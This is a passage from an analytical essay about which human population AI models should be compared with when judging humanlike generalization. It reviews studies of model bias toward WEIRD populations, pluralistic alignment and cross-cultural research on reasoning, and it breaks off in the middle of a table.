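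The paper also reports the average gap between each model's estimates for the world population and what seem to be the success rates of the people tested. A large gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since the world population may do much worse than schoolchildren on school questions. But on TIMSS, the gap was 9 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and between 43 and 45 for the other four models. If all five were estimating the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each other model's by at least 34 points on average.

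Agreement between models wouldn't be enough either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' judgements of question difficulty matched each other much more closely than they matched human results, and that larger models weren't reliably better. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found that every model tested underestimated the difficulty of questions from Brazil's national exam by a nearly constant amount. Researchers can correct such an error if they have recent results from the people concerned, but there are none for the world population. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models answering as simulated examinees can preserve much of the order of questions from easy to hard, though how well they do this varies widely between tests. Romero and colleagues give their models a real success rate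 to start from, which should make the task easier.

The more specific worry is that the models making the estimates share the bias they are supposed to correct. Atari and colleagues found that a language model's own answers were closest to those of Western populations, and its estimates for the whole world may be skewed the same way. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well the method worked. The average correlation was about 0.59 in the first, which included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and about 0.02 in the second, which included Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, but also Singapore, Korea and Finland.

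Romero and colleagues conclude that the method "degrades predictably as cultural distance increases", which is probably too strong. They formed the clusters from the method's own performance, so some gap between them was inevitable, and Finland is a Western country. Their other suggestion, that the models misjudge the stage at which particular curricula cover each topic, fits Finland and Singapore better. On either explanation, the estimates are least trustworthy where English-speaking samples are already least informative. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that their scales could treat particular cultural or educational norms as universal.

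Researchers could test the models' estimates directly by recording them for a few dozen questions, then giving those questions to random samples of people in places that the five collections don't cover. This would cost far less than sampling the whole world and would show whether the estimates can be trusted in those places.

### Questions without right answers

All of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. Moral dilemmas don't have one, so p has no obvious meaning for them. A researcher could define p as the share of people who choose a particular option, but L would then measure how unusual the choice is rather than its difficulty. If people split evenly over whom a car should spare, both options would have level 0.3, which wouldn't measure anyone's ability. The existing scales don't help much either. On the scale for social cognition (reasoning about other people's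 beliefs and intentions), estimated difficulty fell as the rubric level rose, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few hard examples.

Wide sampling and ordinary post-stratification work for moral questions, because the formula needs only each group's share of the population. Kennedy and Gelman applied post-stratification to personality scores, which have no right answers either. A language model's ability to guess the answers of groups that researchers haven't tested may not carry over to moral questions. On a difficult mathematics question, we can reasonably guess that people with less schooling will do worse. We have no such rule for moral dilemmas, and a model that extrapolated from American data could easily have predicted an effect of social distance in Bangladesh and Indonesia, where Tiokhin and colleagues failed to find one.

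*Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well models predict the survey answers of demographic groups, compared with a baseline that gave every group the same average answer. Models beat the baseline in only 157 of 4,440 subgroup scores (about 3.5%). The baseline is hard to beat because it comes from the real survey answers, and a model that starts from a real sample's answers might do better. But the result gives little reason to trust a model's prediction of how an untested group would judge a dilemma.

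### Whom a world average describes

Even if researchers could sample the world perfectly, they would still have to decide whom to include. Romero and colleagues note that the whole population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so this "human level" may be easier for an AI system to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China could also dominate the result and hide how people in small countries and minorities differ.

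A more basic objection is that a world average may not describe anyone. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 35% of group B chose X on the novel item. If the groups are the same size, a model that chose X 52.5% of the time would match the combined population but differ from each group by 17.5 percentage points.

Comparing the full spread of answers instead of the average doesn't solve this if researchers compare one question at a time. Suppose half the world's people answer X to two dilemmas and the other half answer Y to both. A model that picks X or Y at random each time matches the world's 50-50 split on each dilemma. But half the time it answers X to one dilemma and Y to the other, which no person does.

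Romero and colleagues have a good reply when it comes to ability. They use the world population to fix a unit of measurement, much as one could define a unit of length from the average human foot. Such a unit can measure different feet even if no foot is exactly that long, and researchers could likewise place particular groups of people on the finished scale. But to claim that a model generalizes like humans is to claim that it answers as people do, and matching an average that none of them share doesn't make it resemble them. For that claim, researchers would need to keep the groups' answers separate, for example by reporting the human range.

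## The view that the reference should depend on the purpose or be a range of groups

Some researchers would choose the reference population to suit the purpose of the comparison, since many people who compare models with humans aren't asking about the whole species. A hospital might use the people a system will serve, to find out whether it will judge cases as they would. A scientist studying where a model's behavior came from might use the people whose writing and ratings trained it. Other researchers would compare the model with many groups at once and ask whether it falls within their range.

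### The people a system serves or affects

Pluralistic alignment is research on fitting AI systems to people whose values differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that the usual training methods fit a model to people's average preferences and treat the variation as noise. They describe three alternatives. A model could present every reasonable answer to a question, answer from whatever perspective its user specifies, or give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Only the third makes a model like a population in the sense that their answers are distributed similarly, and somebody still has to choose the population.

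The purpose often determines which population should be the reference. If a company uses a model to try out a survey before paying for real respondents, the reference should be the people who will take the survey. For an assistant, the reference might be its users. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that people collaborate better with a system that reasons in familiar ways, because they can predict what it will do. Which ways of reasoning are familiar may differ between countries.

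The reference can also be a single organization. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models with both an organization's decisions and its process for making them. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though some followed the organization's process much more closely than others. This matters for generalization because models that reach the same decisions for different reasons may disagree on new kinds of cases.

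Researchers in this field already tend to choose specific groups. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both a pluralistic goal and a human reference. They counted a paper once for each pairing of goal and reference, which gave 38 entries. The reference was a country or region in 17 entries, a demographic subgroup in 14, and an undivided population in 7.

Smaller groups fit a purpose better but are harder to measure. Suppose a survey divides 1,000 people evenly into 40 groups by combining five age ranges, two genders and four religions. Each group would contain 25 people, so the estimated share choosing an answer would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can exaggerate the differences between groups, so a good test includes questions on which the groups agree.

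This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a model like ChatGPT, but don't answer. If it is everyone who might use the model, the reference is again close to the world population, and its averages again describe nobody. The people a system serves may also differ from those it affects. A program that screens loan applications serves the bank's staff, but its mistakes affect the applicants.

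A model also doesn't always need to resemble people to serve them. Ying and colleagues point out that copying human errors can be counterproductive when a task has a correct answer. A mathematics tutor for group B's schools should be able to predict the mistakes B's students make without making them itself.

### The people whose writing and ratings trained the model

A language model first learns by predicting text, so its answers should resemble those of the people who wrote the text. Developers measure its errors with a quantity called cross-entropy. If writers continue a passage with y in a fraction p(y) of cases, and the model gives y the probability q(y), the average penalty is

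−Σ p(y) log q(y)

The penalty is smallest when q equals p, that is, when the model produces each continuation as often as the writers did. Sorensen and colleagues infer that training on more text from a population should make a model represent that population better. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), base models, which have had only this first stage of training, do partly match the opinions in their training text.

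The training text contains no frequencies to copy for a novel item, so the formula doesn't determine what the model will do. Researchers can still reasonably expect an imitator to extend the habits of the people it imitates, which makes the training population a good reference for explaining a model's answers. If a model trained on group A's writing answers a new problem as group A does, imitation may be enough to explain the answer, whereas an answer like group B's would need a further explanation.

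In practice, it is hard to find out who wrote a model's training text. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a collection of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations, and most of the sites that the team could match to a country were American or British. Developers then filter the pages for quality. One common set of rules removed 31% of the sampled pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 26% from sites in Northern Europe. The sampled pages date from 2020 to 2023, and newer collections may differ.

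Even with public training data, researchers can't trace most of the text to a place. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to try to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion documents in two public training collections, and succeeded for 25.61%. They caution that a region label doesn't show where the author lives, since a company in one country can use another country's domain.

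Later stages of training make the reference population even harder to choose. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to tag training data for cultural content, such as references to customs, food or social norms. It tagged 65% of the web documents they sampled, 12% of the prompts in a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, and less than 1% of the prompts in one for teaching reasoning. The tags are rough, since human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural. More important here, AI systems rather than people rated the answers in one popular dataset, and the reasoning dataset was partly synthetic. A model trained on such data imitates other models as well as people, so no human population fully corresponds to its training.

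This later training can also change how varied a model's answers are. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard methods make models match the spread of human opinion less well. If 70% of the writers would choose X, a base model might choose it about 70% of the time, while the finished model might choose it almost always. The finished model would still give the writers' most common answer, but it would no longer resemble them as a group.

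The people who wrote a model's training text are often not the people it serves. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) describes a comparison in which six models built for Indian languages came no closer to Indian values than Western models did. The average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. Someone who uses the training population as the reference might attribute this to Western text in the training data, but someone who wants a model to represent Indian users would consider it a failure.

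### The human range

When people disagree, it may be a mistake to compare a model with their average or majority answer. Ying and colleagues asked 117 Prolific participants to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and social situations. The participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When asked whether remarks were supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model with a perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore answer quite differently from the people tested. Ying and colleagues recommend that researchers say which population they mean and compare the model with the full spread of that population's answers.

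The largest study of this kind, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), used 4,407 English statements, ranging from plain facts to aphorisms such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". On Mechanical Turk, 2,046 people rated 50 statements each, so about 23 people rated each statement. They said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 models the same two questions. Most of the models were released before 2025.

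They first treated each model as one more participant. A participant's "consensus" is the share of statements on which they side with the human majority, and their "awareness" is the share on which they correctly predict it. The overall score is

√(consensus × awareness)

The models scored within the human range, with 25 of the 35 below the human median. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models of 2024, ranked above only about a third of them.

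However, a high rank on this test doesn't mean a model is typical. A program that always sided with the majority and predicted it correctly would score 100%, but would be more conventional than almost any person.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for a whole population. They treated a 90% probability of answering "yes" as a population in which 90% of people say yes, then scored each statement by how much people agreed about it (consensus) and how well they predicted the majority view (awareness). For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected others to agree. The consensus is 2 × |19/22 − 1/2|, or about 0.73, the awareness is 21/22, or about 0.95, and the combined score is 0.83. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding figures were 95% and only 40%, which give a combined score of 0.60.

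Across all the statements, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at most, while the scores of two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60. The real gap is probably wider, because sampling noise lowers the correlation between two half-samples more than the correlation between a model and the full sample. Many models gave nearly all their probability to one answer where people were divided. So a model can rank well within the range of individual people and still represent the group poorly.

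All the participants were English-speaking residents of the United States, and Nguyen and colleagues say explicitly that this is what they mean by "humans". Their method would work with any population, but they measured the range only among American crowdworkers.

### How wide the range should be

A reference with several populations lets us check whether a model is further from one group than other human groups are. In the invented example, the model is 0.33 from group B on the novel item, and group A is 0.35 from B. Anyone who called the model "not humanlike" because of its distance from B would therefore have to say the same about A.

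That is a fair reply to anyone who treats one population as the standard for all humans, but the test is easy to pass. A coin toss would choose X half the time, which is 0.20 from A and 0.15 from B. That is within the range too, and closer to B than the model is. Adding groups can widen the range but never narrow it, so more diverse human data makes the test easier to pass. The result also depends on which groups the researchers included.

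When researchers check one question at a time, as in the earlier example of two dilemmas, a model can fall within a wide range of human answers while following a rule that no person follows. In the number game, some people who see 2, 4 and 6 settle on "even numbers", so they accept 12 and 14 but reject 7 and 9. Others settle on "numbers below ten" and do the reverse. A model that accepts 7 and 12 but rejects 9 and 14 agrees with one group or the other on each number, but it follows neither rule.

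Matching the spread of answers is a stricter test than falling within the range, but a small overall distance can still hide an important error. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical question that 70%, 20% and 10% of a group answer in three different ways. A model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time has a distance of only 0.1 from the group, but it never gives the answer that 10% of the group holds.

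Ying and colleagues suggest a better approach to the problem in the number game. When a model answers as a particular person or subgroup, its answers should be consistent in the way that person's or subgroup's are. The population's spread should then come from combining many such sets of answers. Testing this requires each participant's answers to several related problems.

### Describing people and choosing whom to resemble

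Whether a model resembles a population is a factual question, separate from whether it should. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) studied both in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* They gave five models, all now several generations old, questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 66 countries between 2017 and 2022. For each question, they compared how often a model and a country's respondents chose each option. They then averaged the similarity across questions and ranked the countries by their similarity to the model.

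They also ranked the countries on each part of the WEIRD label, using membership of the West in Samuel Huntington's classification of civilizations, average years of schooling, industrial competitiveness, income per person and a score for political rights. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A higher value here means the model's answers were closer to those of people in more Western, or more democratic, countries.

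Zhou and colleagues looked for human rights violations by having three language models check each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models flagged it as breaking an article. The researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the models' verdicts were correct for 91% of them.

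| Model | Tau, Western | Tau, democratic | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Violations, Arab charter | Violations, African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
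| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

All five models were closer to the more WEIRD countries, though this tendency was weakest in BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages. BLOOM and Qwen gave answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 2 to 4 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. For example, BLOOM agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". Zhou and colleagues conclude that models become more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs as they represent more cultures.

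The numbers support this conclusion only weakly. GPT-3.5 was at least as close to Western and democratic countries as GPT-4, but its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's under the Universal Declaration and the highest of any model under the ASEAN declaration. BLOOM had the second-lowest rate under the Arab and African charters. The one consistent result is that GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, which may be due more to how OpenAI trained it than to whose values it shares. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were also the three judges, so three of the five models helped to grade their own answers.

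The study is more useful for showing why developers can't decide what to build by likeness alone. One survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents answered "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan, and GPT-3.5 also chose "never". A model meant to predict how people in Tajikistan will answer the survey should say "never" about 23% of the time. But a developer building a family advice service for Tajikistan has good reason not to copy those answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and they suggest limiting it to answers within a range that people consider reasonable. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles, including human rights, though they expect this to resolve the problem only partly.

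Critics can reply that human rights aren't a neutral standard either. The Universal Declaration stresses individual freedoms and the African charter collective rights, while the ASEAN and Arab documents give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. Zhou and colleagues respond that the charters share core principles such as dignity and equality. Those principles are probably enough to condemn wife-beating, but they don't settle every case. The two researchers who checked the sample disagreed about 12% of the answers. One disagreement was over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference.

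Some of the flagged answers didn't express a value. When the survey asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although in some countries it would be true. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that separating a violation from a culturally specific view is difficult and often subjective, and they recommend clearer expert or legal guidelines. The likeness scores don't depend on this dispute, because researchers can measure how far a model is from each country's answers without deciding which answers are acceptable.

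## How far populations differ in reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Researchers who compare models with students or crowdworkers assume that most populations answer unfamiliar problems in much the same way, while those who want a world sample or a range of groups assume that populations differ. Psychologists and anthropologists have found evidence for both positions, but few have tested how people in different places handle problems that are really new to them.

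### Extending a fact from some animals to others

One way to test generalization is to tell people something new about one kind of animal and ask which other kinds it applies to. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes giving this test to American students at Northwestern University and to the Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala and know its wildlife well.

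People sort living things into levels. A red oak is a kind of oak, an oak is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. Coley and colleagues tested how far up these levels people would extend a new fact. The students rated, for example, how likely it was from 1 to 9 that all fish have enzyme X, given that all trout do. The researchers told Itza' participants, for example, that all green agoutis (agoutis are large rodents) are susceptible to a heart disease called eta, then asked whether all other agoutis are too. If the answer was no, they asked whether some are. They chose properties that participants wouldn't know about, so nobody could answer from memory.

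The students and the Itza' were both confident in extending a fact to all oaks, trout or agoutis, but much less confident in extending it to broader groups. Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), in *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, reported the same agreement between the Itza' and people raised in Michigan. Earlier experiments had given some reason to expect a difference, because students in Berkeley treated "tree" and "fish" as their basic everyday categories, whereas people in traditional societies usually treat "oak" and "trout" that way. If these habits governed generalization, the students would have extended a fact confidently to all trees, and the Itza' only to all oaks.

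Coley and colleagues suspect that the Itza' and the students agreed for different reasons. The Itza' have long experience of the animals and plants in question. The students knew little about trout or oaks and may have relied on names, which identify a red oak as a kind of oak but don't identify an oak as a kind of tree. If they are right, a language model could learn this naming pattern from text alone and match both groups' answers while sharing only the students' reason for them.

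In *The Tree of Life* (1997), López, Atran, Coley, Medin and Smith compared how American students and Itza' Maya reason about local mammals. Both groups readily inferred that a disease found in one animal would also affect a similar one. The students also tended to think that a disease was more likely to affect all mammals if it occurred in very different animals (for example, rats and jaguars) than if it occurred in similar ones (rats and mice). The Itza' generally didn't follow this principle and often thought about ecology instead, such as how one animal might catch the disease from another. Experts elsewhere also use ecological and causal knowledge when they reason about their own field, so this difference may be due to what the Itza' know rather than to a distinctively Maya way of thinking.

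### Carrying a nested order over to new items

In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) studied a rule that nests one pair of items inside another, as in the brackets `{ ( ) }` or the sentence "The cat the dog chased ran". They tested American adults, American children aged three to four, three monkeys, and adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. The Tsimane' participants couldn't read and had learned no formal mathematics.

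Four brackets appeared at random places on a screen, and participants had to touch them in a particular order. They practised two lists, such as `{ ( ) }` and `{ [ ] }`, until they got 70% right. The researchers then mixed in a new list made of the two inner pairs, which participants had never seen together. They rewarded every order on this list, so participants' answers reflected their own assumptions about the correct order.

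A participant who had learned to nest brackets would touch them in the order `( [ ] )` or `[ ( ) ]`. One who had only memorized that opening brackets come early and closing brackets late would produce crossed orders, such as `( [ ) ]`, as often as nested ones. A participant who had memorized which bracket follows which would produce `( ) [ ]`. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random touching would give a nested order about 8% of the time.

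| Group | Correct on the practised lists | Nested order on the new list | Answers fitting none of the three patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 97% | 93% | 3% |
| Tsimane' adults | 91% | 63% | 12% |
| American children | 60% | 43% | 25% |
| Monkeys | 68% | 26% | about half |

All three human groups preferred nested orders to crossed ones. Of the answers that were either nested or crossed, the nested share was 74% for the Tsimane' adults, 72% for the children and 48% for the monkeys. Ferrigno and colleagues conclude that this way of generalizing is robust across cultures. Their result is some of the best evidence for the argument from shared cognition, because the Tsimane' adults lacked the schooling that most crowdworkers have had.

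But the two groups of adults differed by 31 percentage points in how often they chose a nested order, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.31. That is nearly as large as the 0.35 between groups A and B in the invented example. A model that always chose a nested order would be at a distance of 0.07 from the American adults and at least 0.37 from the Tsimane' adults.

Some of this gap is probably noise, since the Tsimane' adults also made more mistakes on the practised lists and gave more answers that fitted no pattern. Reading may also have helped the Americans. Regular readers have seen many brackets and know that they come in pairs, so the new list was probably more familiar to them. The task was also easier than most reasoning tests, and the researchers cautioned in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that more complex tasks might give different results.

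In a similar experiment, which used positions on an octagon instead of brackets, participants watched a sequence of positions and predicted the next ones. According to *The language of geometry*, adults, preschoolers and adult members of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with limited access to schooling, all spontaneously used symmetry and rotation to predict them. This again shows that people with very different educations notice the same kinds of pattern. It doesn't show that they do so equally often.

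### Syllogisms and schooling

Findings on logical arguments are less uniform. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave farmers in Uzbekistan syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises imply a conclusion. Sylvia Scribner, Michael Cole and others later did similar work in West Africa and Mexico. Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues retell one of Scribner's examples in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*. A Kpelle man was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr. Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr. Smith is a Kpelle man. The premises imply that he isn't, but the man wouldn't say, explaining that he had "not laid eyes on the man himself".

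The man refused to make a claim about a stranger, which is sensible in most conversations. Scoring his answer as an error would record a failure of logic, even though he drew no wrong conclusion. Schools constantly ask pupils to reason from whatever the question states, whether or not they believe it. Scribner found that people in these societies who had been to school solved such problems much more often than those who had not, and that schooled people from different societies differed little. This suggests that schooling explains most of the gap, although families who send their children to school may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

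If schooling is the main cause of these differences, nationality is a poor predictor of how people will answer. A university student in Monrovia might answer more like a student in Michigan than like a farmer an hour's drive from Monrovia.

### Rules and similarity among university students

To look for differences between people with similar schooling, Norenzayan and colleagues compared European American, Asian American and East Asian university students on problems where a rule or logic favoured one answer and similarity or experience favoured another.

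In one experiment, students learned to sort imaginary animals as coming from Venus or Saturn. Some were given a rule, which was to check whether the animal had at least three of five features. The students then sorted new animals, half of which closely resembled an animal from the other planet. Among those given the rule, the resemblance misled East Asian students more than European Americans. Students who were given no rule and had to rely on memory of earlier animals did equally well in all three cultural groups in the study.

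In another experiment, students saw a drawing, such as a flower, below two groups of four similar drawings. One feature, such as stem length, perfectly separated the groups. The new drawing shared that feature with one group but looked more like the other group overall. When the researchers asked which group the drawing belonged to, students followed the one feature 67% of the time on average, with no reliable difference between the populations. When they asked other students which group the drawing was most similar to, European Americans followed that feature 69% of the time, Asian Americans 46% and East Asians 41%.

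The gap of 28 percentage points between European Americans and East Asians is about as large as the gap in the bracket task. But only 18 people from each group judged similarity, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gap could be modest or very large. The gap also appeared with only one of the two wordings, so it is hard to predict whether a new task, such as the number game or the object-sorting task that Atari and colleagues gave to GPT, would show a similar one.

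The researchers also asked students how convincing they found certain arguments. If all birds have ulnar arteries, it follows with equal certainty that all eagles have them and that all penguins do. Korean students in Seoul found arguments about typical animals like eagles more convincing than those about atypical ones like penguins. European Americans rated the two kinds about equally. This difference appeared in the first half of the test, when each student had seen only one kind of argument. In the second half, typicality affected every group to about the same extent.

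In one study, 87 European American and 99 Korean students judged whether arguments were valid. The two groups were about equally accurate on abstract arguments, which used only letters and unfamiliar words. On arguments about familiar things, an implausible conclusion made the Koreans more likely than the Americans to reject a valid argument. But the groups did not differ in this way on invalid arguments, and the Koreans judged fewer arguments valid overall, even abstract ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from how readily students call any argument valid.

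Norenzayan and colleagues conclude that the groups have the same abilities but prefer different strategies when those strategies conflict. They advise caution about each separate result and base their conclusion on the agreement among four quite different experiments. That is reasonable, and the experiments probably show some difference in habits. Upbringing seems a more likely cause than ancestry, because the Asian American students, who had grown up in the United States, answered like European Americans or fell between the other two groups. The experiments are weaker evidence of how large the difference is, and they compared students at two universities rather than "Westerners" and "East Asians" in general.

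### Effects that recur across countries

The best evidence that people are similar comes from large replications, in which researchers repeat published experiments in many places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) reports repetitions of 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The effects, usually the difference that a change in the question made to people's answers, varied little between more and less WEIRD samples. Their size depended more on the experiment than on who took part.

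*Many Labs 2* found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, which seriously challenges the claim that WEIRD participants are unusual. But Klein and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, and only 15 of the 28 experiments produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. An effect that doesn't exist anywhere will look the same in Boston and Nairobi, so the failed replications provide little evidence about whether people reason alike.

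Prospect theory has fared better. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. Under the theory, people often prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble that pays as much on average (the certainty effect), and their attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses (the reflection effect). Ruggeri et al. (2020) gave 17 of the original questions, translated into 13 languages, to 4,098 people in 19 countries.

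With all countries pooled, 15 of the 17 questions produced a clear preference. Within single countries, 81% of the tests gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. This rate ranged from 69% to 94% between countries and from 15% to 100% between questions. Five of the theory's six effects appeared consistently in all 19 countries, while the sixth, the reflection effect, appeared in 73% of the tests. Effect sizes varied between countries by more than chance would explain, and 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

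This is strong evidence that the main patterns aren't peculiar to the Americans, Israelis and Swedes whom Kahneman and Tversky tested, but not that they hold for everyone else. Fourteen of the 19 countries were European, and none was in Africa or South Asia. Two-thirds of the participants had been to university, and in mainland China 86% had. If schooling matters as much as the syllogism research suggests, these samples left out many of the people most likely to answer differently.

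The widest study examined temporal discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022), 13,629 people in 61 countries chose between hypothetical payments. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the researchers scaled the amounts to local incomes elsewhere. They scored each person from 0 (always waits for the larger gain) to 19 (always takes the money now), and counted choices about losses in a similar way.

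People discounted the future in every country studied. The average discounting score ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, and differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in scores. Five inconsistencies that earlier experiments had found, such as discounting gains more steeply than losses, also occurred in every country. Differences between countries explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in the main inconsistencies. Ruggeri and colleagues call discounting "globalizable (though not universal)", meaning that it occurs in every population but not in every person.

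### The same direction or the same size

When researchers say an effect is the same everywhere, they usually mean it goes in the same direction. That is enough to support a theory of how people think, but not to substitute one population for another in a comparison with a model, because the comparison depends on how often the model and the population give each answer.

People in every country discount future rewards, but how much they do so varies widely. If discounting scores in Japan followed a bell curve, the average Argentine score would be higher than about 96% of Japanese scores. Japan and Argentina are the two most extreme of 61 countries, so most pairs are much closer, but a model that gave typically Japanese answers would still match Argentina poorly. *Universal time preference*, which combined country-level results from several studies, also found that patience varies by region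 and is generally high in English-speaking countries and in Central and Northern Europe. WEIRD samples would therefore tend to overstate how patient people are elsewhere.

The percentages of variation are also easy to misread. It sounds as if a country hardly matters when it explains less than 20% of the differences between people. In the invented example, 70% of group A and 35% of group B chose X on the novel item. If the groups are equally large, 52.5% of everyone chose X, and the share of variation that lies between the groups is

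0.175² / (0.525 × 0.475) ≈ 0.12

The two groups differ by 35 percentage points, which is large enough that the choice of group decides whether the model counts as humanlike. Yet group membership explains only 12% of the variation, and disagreement within each group accounts for the other 88%. This variation within groups is a good reason not to stereotype individuals, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the groups.

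Two populations can show an effect of exactly the same size and still give different answers. Suppose a change of wording lowers the share choosing an option from 70% to 60% in one country and from 35% to 25% in another. The effect is 10 percentage points in both, so a replication study would correctly report no variation in the effect. But a model that matched the first country under both wordings would differ from the second by 35 points each time.

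The replications and the studies of reasoning style conflict less than they seem to. The replications are larger and more reliable, and they make it very unlikely that people in different countries think in fundamentally different ways. A researcher who wants to know whether a model shows the certainty effect at all can reasonably test it against an American sample. But the replications give little support to the stronger assumption that American answers represent everyone's, and the bracket and discounting results are evidence against it.

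### Whether a test measures the same thing in two populations

A gap between two populations' answers doesn't show by itself that they reason differently. That inference requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which one can write as

P(y | x, r, g) = P(y | x, r)

x is the question, y is an answer, r is a person's way of reasoning, and g is their group. The equation means that two people who reason the same way are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they come from. If it holds, a gap between groups must come from a difference in r. If it fails, the gap may come from something else, such as how people understood the question.

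In the discounting study, some of the gap between Argentina and Japan reflects good reasoning about different circumstances. Argentina had high inflation at the time, and Ruggeri and colleagues found that discounting was much stronger where inflation was extreme. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $550 at the end of that year will buy only what $367 buys today, so anyone choosing between that payment and $500 now should take the $500, however patient they are. Scaling the amounts to local incomes doesn't remove this effect of inflation.

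Knowledge can have the same effect. When the Itza' considered how a disease might spread, they used information that the students didn't have, and the students might have reasoned similarly about a subject they knew well. Coley and colleagues later studied American tree experts and report that differences within a culture are often more striking than differences between cultures.

Unfamiliarity with tests is harder to separate from a lack of schooling, because most people learn how tests work at school. Either could explain the Kpelle man's reply and part of the gap on the bracket task, where the Tsimane' adults had to learn an arbitrary sequence from a stranger's screen.

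Researchers can check for some of these problems. Norenzayan and colleagues had their materials translated into Korean and back, and asked separate groups in both countries how typical each animal was and how believable each conclusion was. These checks make it less likely that the Koreans answered differently only because they had different ideas about animals such as penguins. But Coley and colleagues used a nine-point scale with the students and yes-or-no questions with the Itza'. Readers can still compare where each group's confidence drops, but not how confident the two groups were.

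A failure of measurement invariance, like the misunderstandings of economic games that Baumard and Sperber suggest, matters a great deal to the claim that a model generalizes as a population does, even though it doesn't change how closely the model's answers match that population's. For example, a model that always chose to take the money immediately would match many Argentine answers during high inflation but stop matching them once prices stabilized.

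### A study that could settle the question

Most studies compare two or three groups that differ in several ways at once. American adults and Tsimane' adults differ in schooling, literacy, language and experience with screens, so their answers alone can't show which difference matters. A better study would vary these separately, recruiting people with and without secondary schooling in each of several countries, in person and outside universities, and giving them all the same new problems.

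The problems would need to come in several versions so that each explanation makes a different prediction. Some would involve invented animals, and others local animals that participants know well. In some, applying a rule and judging by similarity would lead to different answers, while in others they would lead to the same answer, as a check that participants understood the task.

| Possible cause of a gap between countries | What the study should find |
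|---|---|
| Schooling | The gap is small between people with equal schooling and large between schooled and unschooled people in the same country |
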